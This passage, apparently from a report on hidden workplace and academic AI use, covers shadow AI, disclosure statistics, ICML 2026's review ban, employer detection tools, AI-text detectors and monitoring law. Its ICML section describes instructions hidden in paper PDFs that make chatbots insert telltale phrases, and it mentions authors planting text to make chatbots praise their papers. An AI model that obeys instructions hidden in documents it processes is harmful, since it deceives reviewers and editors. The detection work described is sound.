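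A strict ban can discourage workers from disclosing AI use. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers to disclose any use, but freelancers tended to stay silent because disclosure would prove they had broken the rule. They were much more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Freelancers may be more cautious than employees because they can lose a contract suddenly, but an employee who breaks a ban must also choose between staying silent and admitting it.

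Unfinished rules can also lead people to hide their AI use. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 professionals in Britain and elsewhere, leaving out anyone whose employer banned generative AI. One cybersecurity engineer would not tell colleagues that she used AI daily while her organization's AI policy was still in draft. She thought everyone used AI and nobody said so. Even a short provisional rule, such as a list of tools and data that are certainly fine, would let people like her speak up.

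### Poor tools, workload and job fears

Australian leaders at 26 of the 27 organizations in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* knew of unapproved AI use, and they mostly described it as a practical response to work pressure. Staff wanted help with drafting, summarizing and research, but the approved tools came late, cost too much or could not handle the company's data. Some databases dated from the 1980s. Organizations with budget cycles of four or five years struggled to buy tools that changed every few months. At one organization, staff were already using ChatGPT by the time the policy was written, and they kept using it afterward.

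These are reasons for using unapproved tools, not for hiding their use. But staff who use an unapproved tool can't explain how they finished a report so quickly without admitting to a breach, so a bad approved tool indirectly leads to concealment. The one organization that reported no unapproved use had blocked public AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Its leader may not have known what staff did on their phones, and other leaders warned that blocking moves AI use to personal devices, "where we can't see it at all". Neither the report of no unapproved use nor the warning about blocking is backed by measurements.

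There is less evidence that people hide AI use because they fear for their jobs. About two in five respondents in the Melbourne survey expected AI to replace jobs in their area, and almost half worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. These worries push people to use AI and also give them a reason to hide from managers how much of the job it can do. The researchers did not ask whether the people who feared for their jobs were the ones who hid their AI use.

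Fear of extra work has slightly better support as a reason for hiding AI use. Employees learn to stop admitting that AI saved them time if their manager responds each time with another assignment. Hwang and colleagues cite research on clients with "inflated expectations", who make unrealistic demands because they assume AI will make up the difference. In the Melbourne survey, about a quarter of employees said AI had increased their workload, though more said it had reduced it.

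### When managers break the rules

Senior people do not reliably set a good example. In the Melbourne survey, high earners were more likely than others to break AI policies, even after the researchers controlled for frequency of AI use. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that seniority may make people feel entitled to decide for themselves. One of the Australian leaders admitted to preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool, and others said that IT administrators, who can install anything, deployed AI tools without asking.

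Executives who follow the rules can also encourage others to break them. At several of the Australian organizations, staff took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, although the formal rules had not yet been updated. If a director praises AI in a speech but the written policy forbids it, staff have to guess which to follow, and many will use AI but hide it because of the policy.

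Managers who hide their own AI use give their staff more reason to think it is something to hide. A data analyst whom Xia and colleagues interviewed had assumed that only junior staff used AI, and was surprised to learn that his boss used it for high-level reports.

### What concealment costs

In an early case of leaked data, Canale and Soulis write, Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Organizations in the Australian study have since found similar uploads, including code that contained personal information, which counted as a privacy breach. Most of the leaders considered the incidents they had found minor and well-intentioned, but others may have gone undetected.

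An upload does the same initial damage whether or not the employee hides it, but hiding it limits how the firm can respond. A firm that hears about a mistaken upload the same day can warn the customers and try to get the file deleted quickly, as happened at the Japanese fitness company. It can do much less if it finds out a year later.

The most quoted estimate of the cost comes from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches. According to Canale and Soulis, organizations with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach than others, and one in five had a breach involving shadow AI. IBM studied organizations that had already had a breach, so the one-in-five figure doesn't apply to all companies. The extra $670,000 may not be caused by AI, since companies with a lot of unapproved AI probably have weaker security in general and may take longer to notice any kind of breach.

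Hidden use can also let errors through. Two-thirds of AI users in the Melbourne survey had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. A supervisor who doesn't know that a chatbot helped write a legal submission may trust the junior's usual standard of care instead of looking up the citations.

But disclosure helps only if it changes how people check the work. The Microsoft reviewers left about as many comments on code labeled as AI-assisted as on unlabeled code, although three of the four pieces contained planted bugs. They may have checked all the code carefully, or considered the label too ordinary to act on. A company that wants to catch errors through disclosure has to tell reviewers what to check when they see the label.

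The least visible harm of hiding AI use is that colleagues don't learn from one another. A software engineer in Xia and colleagues' study learned at a team meeting that an AI assistant could write tests for his code, which he hadn't thought of. Another participant used AI to fix a colleague's Excel formula without telling her, so she thought he was a genius and didn't learn how to fix the next one.

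Some of the professionals saw hiding their AI use as a mark of skill. They removed the words and flat phrasing that would give away a chatbot's draft, and were proud that nobody could tell. This often improved the work, because they also corrected errors and added what they knew about the client. But when an expert does this well, less experienced colleagues get the impression that the expert wrote the report without AI. They don't see the chatbot's draft or the corrections, which would have taught them what to check in their own AI drafts.

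## Disclosure rules and an enforced ban in scientific publishing

Researchers have much the same reasons as other professionals for keeping quiet about a chatbot's help, but they publish their work, so outsiders can count how many disclose it. Scientific publishing has also tried both trust and checking on a large scale. Most journals have authors declare their AI use and take their word for it. In 2026 the organizers of a large machine learning conference had thousands of reviewers agree not to use AI, then secretly checked whether they complied.

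### Journals that take authors' word

A disclosure rule permits AI use if the user declares it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required a declaration, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without a declaration. He and Bu then estimated how much AI-assisted writing had appeared in 5.2 million papers from these journals since 2021.

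They used a method that Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, had applied to over a million papers. It estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers without identifying which papers contain it. Chatbots overuse certain words. Suppose one such word appears in 2% of the abstracts people write and 12% of those chatbots write. If 4% of a month's abstracts contain the word, chatbots most likely wrote a fifth of that month's abstracts. The real method uses all the adjectives at once and finds the mix of human and chatbot text that best fits their frequencies.

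By this measure, AI-assisted writing grew rapidly from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Three other methods showed the same trend. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, reached a similar result by searching the full text of papers for words such as "additionally" and "crucial" and comparing their growth after 2022 with their fastest growth in earlier years. Gray concluded that AI tools had probably helped to produce more than 10% of the papers published in 2024. Ordinary words such as "red" and "blue" showed no similar increase.

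A disclosure rule allows AI use, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce that use, although the title of He and Bu's paper treats the parallel growth as a failure. A fairer test is whether authors disclose. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, about 0.1%. The share rose from about one paper in 10,000 at the start of 2023 to about one in 230 two years later. Even then, roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI, about 40 for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with AI policies. Since about 70% of journals had one, authors seem to have been no more likely to disclose where a rule required it, although 76 papers are too few to settle this.

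The ratio of 40 to 1 overstates how many authors broke a rule. The method can't distinguish a paper that a chatbot polished from one that a chatbot wrote, and Gray notes that most people in publishing think copyediting needs no disclosure. Some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before there was a rule. But even if nine in ten of the AI-assisted papers needed no declaration, four in every 40 would have needed one, and only one of those four had it.

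He and Bu suggest that authors rarely declare AI use because they fear for their reputations. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) also emphasized this explanation. Glynn, a researcher whom Bradford interviewed for The Scientist, instead blamed vague rules, such as those that exempt "light editing" without defining its limits.

### Disclosure as part of the submission

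Disclosure is far more common at two computer science conferences, which publish full papers much as journals do. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. ICLR encouraged authors to give the statement its own section, and EMNLP let them put it in a submission checklist. ICLR also rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it, but only after a senior reviewer has found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference.

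Computer scientists probably use AI more than most researchers, and many of these papers are newer than He and Bu's, so the forms don't account for the whole gap. But the gap is so wide that asking authors for a statement at submission probably helps. In the experiments on honesty oaths, too, a promise worked slightly better when people made it just before they acted.

It is harder to tell whether the statements are honest or just form-filling. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. It said that a language model had polished the text but had played no part in the ideas or the analysis, and a detector of AI-written text classified it as AI-generated. Other statements also look defensive. Nearly half of those at ICLR listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, while only 23% declared that the authors took responsibility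 for the work. In the researchers' survey of 109 computer scientists, 71% expected such a declaration, and respondents considered a list of tasks done without AI the least necessary detail.

Authors also disclosed the least controversial uses most often. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 2.1% mentioned generating artificial data, although the scientists surveyed considered disclosure much more important for the data. Authors may be hiding the uses that matter, but far more people surely use AI to fix their English than to invent a dataset, which could also explain the difference. The duplicated statement makes up less than 1% of those at ICLR, and a copied statement can be accurate. Mohapatra and Pruthi themselves recommend a template, though theirs has blanks for the tasks and for how the authors checked the results.

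Mirończuk (2026) points out in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that even an accurate disclosure, such as "I used model X to suggest citations", doesn't show whether the author read the citations or could defend the claims that rest on them.

NeurIPS 2026 checked whether authors had followed its AI rule for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the text substantially themselves, state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The organizers then ran all 969 submissions through a commercial text detector (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 (18%). For another 123 (13%), authors had to show drafts from before and after they used AI or face rejection. The chairs concluded that they could not rely on authors' declarations. Their evidence came mostly from the detector, which can make mistakes, so the share of false attestations is uncertain.

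The declarations did affect the penalties, and admitting to AI use was safer than keeping quiet about it. The chairs usually acted only if the detector gave a paper a score of at least 0.8, but 0.5 was enough for rejection if the authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. This lower threshold applied to 22 papers.

### A ban with a hidden check

The largest test of enforcement took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. Researchers review one another's work, and ICML requires each paper to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. The conference had banned AI in reviewing the year before. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40% of the past reviewers surveyed strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. The organizers therefore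 offered one policy that banned AI in reviewing and another that allowed it.

ICML's conservative policy prohibited language models at every stage, apart from accidental use through web searches and grammar checkers. Its permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper, suggest points or draft the review.

Authors could require that only reviewers under the ban judge their paper, and 29% of papers carried this requirement. Reviewers also stated a preference, and half accepted either policy. Apart from a few hundred late recruits, the organizers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either policy. Reviewers faced some pressure to accept the ban, because any reviewer who was also an author on a paper that required it had to be willing to follow it.

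The organizers then built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in their reviews. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear. A person would almost never use both by accident. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and someone read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

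*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban. ICML deleted these reviews and removed from the reviewer pool 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as the nominee for a submitted paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for, about 2% of submissions.

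### What the check missed

The organizers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes tens of thousands written by people who were free to use AI for some purposes. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the ban covered about 53,000 reviews, of which 1.5% detectably broke it. The share of people is higher still. About 63% of some 17,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so the 506 reviewers were between 4% and 5% of that group.

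All of these figures are lower bounds. In the organizers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer could also find the instruction and remove it, or rewrite the chatbot's answer. Someone who asked a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided would break the ban without leaving a trace. The technique was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so the organizers probably found only the most careless users.

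In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues in July 2026, 22.5% of 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey excluded everyone the organizers had already identified as using one. If the respondents were typical, about 26% of reviewers under the ban used AI, and the organizers found roughly one in six of them. The respondents were volunteers and included too many award-winning reviewers, though adjusting for the awards barely changed the result.

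A one-in-six chance of losing a paper, which may represent months of work, should outweigh a few hours saved on a review. The number of people who took the risk suggests that they didn't know about the check or, more plausibly, knew that their way of using AI would escape it. The chance of being caught depends on how a person breaks the rule, and is much higher for someone who pastes in a whole review than for someone who asks a chatbot a question about the paper.

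The ban changed reviewers' behavior. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,900 reviewers who had agreed to either policy to the ban or the permissive policy. In a sample of 500 reviews from each group, a text detector classified 48% of those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The ban had no detectable effect on which papers ICML accepted.

The experiment varied the rule but not its enforcement, so it can't show whether people complied because they had promised to or because they feared the check ICML had said it was planning. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% cited the policy. That is encouraging for norm-based governance, since reviewers who used AI carefully were unlikely to be caught, but some may have been thinking of the penalty.

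Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use of AI, most often brainstorming feedback or questions, compared with 22.5% under the other policy. This is not a fair test of the two rules, because most reviewers under the permissive policy had asked for access to AI. Many said they had been unsure what was allowed, and others blamed their workload. Nobody punished them, and doing so would have been difficult. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that text detectors can't enforce a rule that allows polishing. The ICML organizers knew when they allowed polishing that they were giving up some possible enforcement tools.

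### Objections and replies

Some researchers consider the hidden instructions a form of entrapment. After NeurIPS adopted a similar method for its 2026 reviews, Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote on LinkedIn that it "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship reviewing depends on. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. His suspicion was reasonable, since authors had already tried to trick chatbots into praising their papers.

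Nihar Shah, who was responsible for scientific integrity at ICML 2026, replied that reviewers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI reviews. The organizers also argued that a system based on trust needs action against people who break agreed rules. They have the stronger case on entrapment, because the hidden text tempted nobody to use a chatbot and affected only those who already had. It was covert surveillance, but narrow, and the people ICML penalized had agreed to the rule. Auer's mistake is a stronger objection, because it shows that a secret check can lead honest people to suspect one another. NeurIPS had to tell reviewers who noticed the text not to hold it against the authors.

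The penalties also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML had warned them in *Peer-review Ethics* that it could reject every submission by a reviewer who broke the AI policy. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues justify the nomination rule in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as a way for authors to return the service they receive. On this view, a paper's authors share responsibility for giving the conference an honest review.

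But shared punishment works best when people can influence one another, and co-authors had little influence over each other's reviewing. ICML showed a reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so co-authors might not have known that their colleague was under the ban. A doctoral student could lose a first publication because of a review the student never saw. The warning may lead authors to nominate reviewers more carefully next time, but they can't supervise confidential reviewing.

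The most serious practical objection is that the method is easy to evade, as the organizers conceded. Some survey respondents called it "already obsolete", and Auer found the NeurIPS instructions simply by converting a PDF to Word. Similarly, according to Gray, some of the best-known words that give away AI writing suddenly stopped spreading after several studies publicized them in the spring of 2024. But the organizers' method still caught 506 reviewers, who could have read about it, so publicity does not make a check useless against people in a hurry.

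Many respondents therefore wanted conferences to judge the reviews instead of policing how people write them. Other institutions are moving in that direction. arXiv, the largest online archive of scientific papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, now bans authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Another proposal is that conferences supply an approved AI tool that records how reviewers use it. NeurIPS has been testing such a tool with volunteers. It logs everything they type but replaces their names with random codes.

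### What carries over to employers

Reviewers work unpaid and on their own computers, so ICML, much like an employer whose staff use AI on personal phones, could see only the work they submitted. An employer could mark sensitive documents in the same way, and would catch an analyst who pasted a chatbot's summary of a marked contract into a memo. It would miss a clerk who uploaded a customer's file and only read the answer, and in both cases the document would already have left the firm. The method is therefore better at finding unreviewed AI output than at protecting confidential data.

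The choice of policies may be more useful to copy. Just as some authors want no AI used on their manuscripts, some clients may want none used on their case files, and a firm could give them staff who are willing to work that way. The firm would need to remind those staff often, because nearly 10% of the ICML reviewers surveyed did not report knowing which policy they had worked under, even though a reminder had appeared on every paper.

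Journals received few disclosures when the rule sat in a policy document that people rarely read. A firm will probably get more if it puts the question on the form staff use to submit a report. To avoid identical answers, it should ask about particular tasks and what the person checked, and sometimes compare the answers with the work. NeurIPS's lower threshold for people who had denied using AI is also a sensible precedent, because it gave authors a reason to be honest that did not depend on goodwill.

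Managers should also be careful with the figures from such checks, because a low rate of flagged documents can make a problem look minor. At ICML, a rate of one percent was compatible with about a quarter of the people under the ban having broken it.

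## What an employer can and cannot detect

Conference organizers see only the reviews that people submit. An employer can usually see much more, because it owns the laptops, runs the network and pays for the software. How much this helps depends on whether the employer is looking for an unapproved tool, a leaked file or an undeclared chatbot draft.

### Logs and network filters

Logs from approved AI tools are the easiest records for an employer to obtain. Depending on the product, they show who used the tool and when, and sometimes what people typed or uploaded. They don't cover other tools, and they can look normal even when something has gone wrong. One leader in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, the study of Australian infrastructure operators, worried that AI analysis could reveal what a colleague earns without breaching any access control. Suppliers also switch on AI features in software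 a company already uses, sometimes with only a line of small print as warning, so the company may not know it has AI use to log.

A network filter compares the sites that staff visit with a catalog of known services, and records or blocks the matches. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's version covers more than 31,000 applications but cannot discover one that is missing from its catalog. A filter also registers a connection without identifying the program that made it, so an approved application and an employee's own script look alike if both contact the same AI provider. The filter misses laptops outside the office unless they route their traffic through the company, and an AI model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic to detect.

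With more intrusive methods, researchers have inferred the topic of 53% of a chatbot's encrypted answers from patterns in network traffic. Canale and Soulis think this comes uncomfortably close to reading the content, which an employer rarely needs to do to learn which tools its staff use.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention software can stop a harmful upload while allowing a harmless one to the same site. One Australian operator's system recorded more than 1,300 events in a month, or about 60 per working day. Another operator learned from its logs that staff were uploading "a huge volume of documents" to ChatGPT.

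Someone has to read the alerts to find out whether an event is a breach. The software works best on things with a recognizable form, such as card numbers or files labeled confidential, and less well on text without one, such as a lawyer's description of a client's divorce. One of the Australian leaders considered the software effective only "to some extent", and another pointed out that staff can always photograph a screen.

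### Expenses and accounts

A finance department can look for AI subscriptions in expense claims and card statements, and an IT department can look for accounts that staff opened with a work email address. The company already holds these records, so the check takes little work and intrudes little on staff. At least one Australian operator knew that its staff had their own subscriptions and planned to end them once Microsoft Copilot arrived.

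These records show that someone obtained a tool, but not what they entered into it. They also miss most use of free public tools, which most AI users in the Melbourne survey had used.

### Finding AI agents on company laptops

Canale and Soulis's November 2026 study tested how well software on a laptop can find unapproved AI agents. They sorted agents into nine classes:

- coding agents that run from a command line
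- desktop applications
- code editors built around AI
- AI add-ons for other editors
- programs that run AI models on the laptop
- browsers with built-in agents
- toolkits for building agents
- home-made scripts
- supporting software, such as MCP servers

They also described six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, its behavior while running, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use. A commercial coding agent on the first author's laptop left all six. A short homemade script that acted in the same way left evidence only of its behavior and network connection, so a list of installed software would have missed it.

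Behavior alone is a poor way to identify AI agents, because ordinary programs also connect to outside services and run commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioral twins if they act identically but only one contacts an AI service. A detector that relies only on behavior has to flag both or neither. Their program, Agent Detector, therefore uses a catalog of 184 entries to find connections to known AI services, then checks whether the connecting program also runs commands.

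Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop with 12 imitation agents, which contacted real AI services using invalid passwords and ran harmless commands. They also ran nine ordinary workloads, including three behavioral twins, to check for false alarms. They ran everything five times and counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, of 9 |
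|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. The program caught two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five, and it found 11 when the researchers ran it with administrator rights. They had also corrected it after earlier versions failed some of these same tests. Because they tested only nine ordinary workloads, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in three. The table is better evidence of the ways each method fails than of its failure rate.

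Detection also depends on when the scan runs. In the main test, scans ran within seconds of an agent starting. In a separate experiment, Agent Detector scanned at random moments while an agent worked on and off, and found it in 15 of 40 scans. In normal use it scans once an hour. If that detection rate held and the scans were independent, someone who used such an agent for five hours would have about a 90% chance of being detected at least once, but a single short session would probably go unnoticed.

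Some AI providers share network addresses with unrelated services. Agent Detector can identify a connection to one of these providers only from the laptop's temporary record of recently visited addresses, which expired within five minutes in the tests. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept one such connection open.

Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the laptop), and one that reached its AI model through an unlisted intermediary. Canale and Soulis did not try to cover Macs, personal devices or agents that run entirely in the cloud. Their program never reads content and does not monitor web browsers, which they leave to network filters, so it would not detect an adviser pasting a client's letter into ChatGPT's website. It can also report a tool as active when only a background service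 is running. Its findings are a good reason to ask an employee about their AI use, but they don't show that the employee broke a rule about data.

### Why an AI-text detector is weak evidence against one person

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording whether a person or a chatbot wrote a document. For example, a firm might check 1,000 documents with a detector that catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

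| Share of documents written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged document is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 14 | 94% |
| 2% | 16 | about 20 | 45% |

When fewer documents contain AI writing, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong, even if the detector is equally accurate. A firm whose staff nearly all follow a ban on AI drafting would therefore make the least reliable accusations. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written documents and its errors are independent, an employee who writes 100 documents a year without AI would have an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

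The best current detectors do much better than this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 9,687 human-written English texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other studies also find few false positives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), an earlier version of Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. At that rate, the 20 wrong flags in the table would fall to 0.2.

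If an employer uses a good detector on ordinary English prose, wrongly accusing people who wrote every word themselves is no longer the main danger. Other tools can be very inaccurate. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports rates of 8% and 38% for two commercial tools on Arabic.

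Many workplace rules allow some AI help, but a detector responds to the wording that AI leaves behind. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract, although neither had flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* found a rate of only about 3%. That study told its models to preserve the text's structure and meaning, and counted only reviews that the detectors labeled as AI-written outright. How often permitted editing triggers a flag depends heavily on how much the AI changes and on what counts as a flag.

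Frontier models may partly solve this. Desai and colleagues also asked them to judge whether a person or AI had supplied a document's ideas. When people had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading closed models wrongly credited AI with the ideas in about 1% to 4% of cases. That is close to the 2% in the worked example, so many of the flags will again be wrong if nearly everyone uses AI for permitted polishing and few people have it do their thinking.

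Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text, and the miss rate can change with each new AI model. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. Pangram has since replaced the version they tested, but a firm can't assume that last year's accuracy figure applies to the chatbot its staff use today.

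Some people also use software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of AI-written texts were still flagged after rewriting, whereas the study of polished reviews found that detectors still labeled most disguised AI reviews as at least partly AI. The two studies used different rewriting methods, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Where the software works, a firm that relies on detectors to decide whom to punish will catch people who edited with AI openly while missing those who hid it.

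Bias against non-native speakers has been a serious worry since 2023, when a test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students found that one flagged nearly 98% of them as AI-written (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025). The best tools seem to have improved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program and found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants. Two commercial detectors wrongly flagged 0.8% and 0.3% of the people who applied before ChatGPT's release.

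There is less evidence on other groups. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general ones. The detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current products. An employer would still need to test a detector on writing like its staff's before relying on it.

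A manager's intuition is no substitute for a detector. In Isley and colleagues' study, five admissions officers judged essays that the detector had classified as human-written or AI-written. Given one of each, they would have rated the AI-written essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, so a mistaken suspicion can lower an honest writer's marks.

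Detectors are more useful for measuring how common AI writing is across a whole firm. If a share *f* of documents is flagged, the true share in the worked example is (*f* − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, so 254 flags in 1,000 documents gives an estimate of 30% without accusing anyone. Isley and colleagues used a detector this way and found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. An employer could use the same method to learn whether its ban on AI drafting has failed. The estimate is accurate only if the assumed detection rate is correct, and the actual rate changes as staff switch models.

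### Reviewing the work itself

Checking a report's figures and looking up its citations can reveal errors made by an AI or an analyst, on any device. This is the most direct check an employer has on unreviewed AI output. It takes a skilled person's time, so a firm may have to examine a random sample in depth and give the riskiest documents a fuller review.

Review is much less useful for finding out who did the thinking. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the writer's own explanation before drawing any conclusion from a detector. A revision history that shows three pages added at once suggests AI use, but the writer may have pasted them from private notes. Asking the writer to explain the argument and defend its weakest assumption is a better test of understanding, but it can't establish who wrote the first draft, because someone who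 studied a chatbot's answer carefully may explain it well.

### The personal phone

When staff use AI on a personal phone or home computer, the employer has only the finished work and what staff choose to tell it. Suppose a paralegal photographs a client's letter and asks a chatbot on the phone to summarize it. The firm's logs show that someone opened the letter, which is part of the job. The summary may be accurate, and even a closer review of it would not reveal that the letter left the firm.

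Hidden instructions like ICML's would reveal such a leak only afterward, if at all. Penalties do little to deter leaks that are this hard to detect, so the firm has to restrict access to the document instead. One Australian leader said that only a few well-trained people could access the organization's most sensitive systems. Restricting access limits how much anyone can leak, but a firm can't withhold the letters its paralegals need to read.

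The gap also makes the employer's statistics hard to interpret. If blocked uploads fall by half after a firm installs a filter, staff may have learned the rule or moved to their phones. To find out which, the firm would need to ask them or check whether use of the approved tool rose at the same time.

### Legal limits on monitoring

Privacy law would limit an employer's ability to close this gap by inspecting personal phones, and it also limits what the employer may do on its own laptops.

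In the European Union, monitoring identifiable employees normally falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis explain that an employer needs a legal basis, typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities need a different basis for their official tasks. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can seldom refuse freely. Clicking "I accept" on a monitoring notice shows that staff received the information, but does not alone make the monitoring lawful.

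The employer must collect only the data its purpose requires and tell staff about it. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must also assess in writing whether it is necessary and proportionate. Even a program that records only the names of AI tools can produce an hourly timeline of someone's working day, so a firm should limit how long it keeps the records and who can see them.

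National laws also limit monitoring. French employers must tell staff about a monitoring device before using it to collect their personal information. Firms with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, a body that represents staff, before introducing it. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. Users receive no notification of Microsoft's agent-discovery scans, according to its guidance for administrators, but a French firm would still have to inform its staff before running them. Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further. An employer there generally needs the works council's agreement, or an arbitration ruling, to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

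The United Kingdom kept similar data protection rules after it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises employers to have a clear purpose for monitoring, choose the least intrusive means, inform workers, and monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because less intrusive methods such as ID cards were available. British employers do not generally need a works council's agreement to monitor staff.

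In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the UK as well as EU countries, ruled that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. They should have asked whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring, how far it went, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

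American employers have more freedom to monitor staff than European ones. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but makes exceptions for consent and for some monitoring in the ordinary course of business. An employer can therefore do a good deal of monitoring on company systems if staff accept a clear notice. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgment, and Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. Federal labor law forbids employers to spy on union organizing. California comes closest to the European approach. Its privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, and lets those businesses collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose.

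## Combining norms and checks at work

A third position is that institutions should combine norms and checks. An employer can find an unapproved program on a company laptop but not a photo of a client's letter on a paralegal's phone, so one method of enforcement is unlikely to suit both. Supporters of the combined approach draw on modified honor codes, a theory of how governments should regulate business, and the way aviation authorities learn about near misses.

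Modified honor codes are the simplest way to combine norms and checks because they apply the same mix of trust and checking to everyone. McCabe linked them to less cheating than having no code. Responsive regulation and aviation reporting vary the mix according to how a person behaves.

### Persuading first, escalating later

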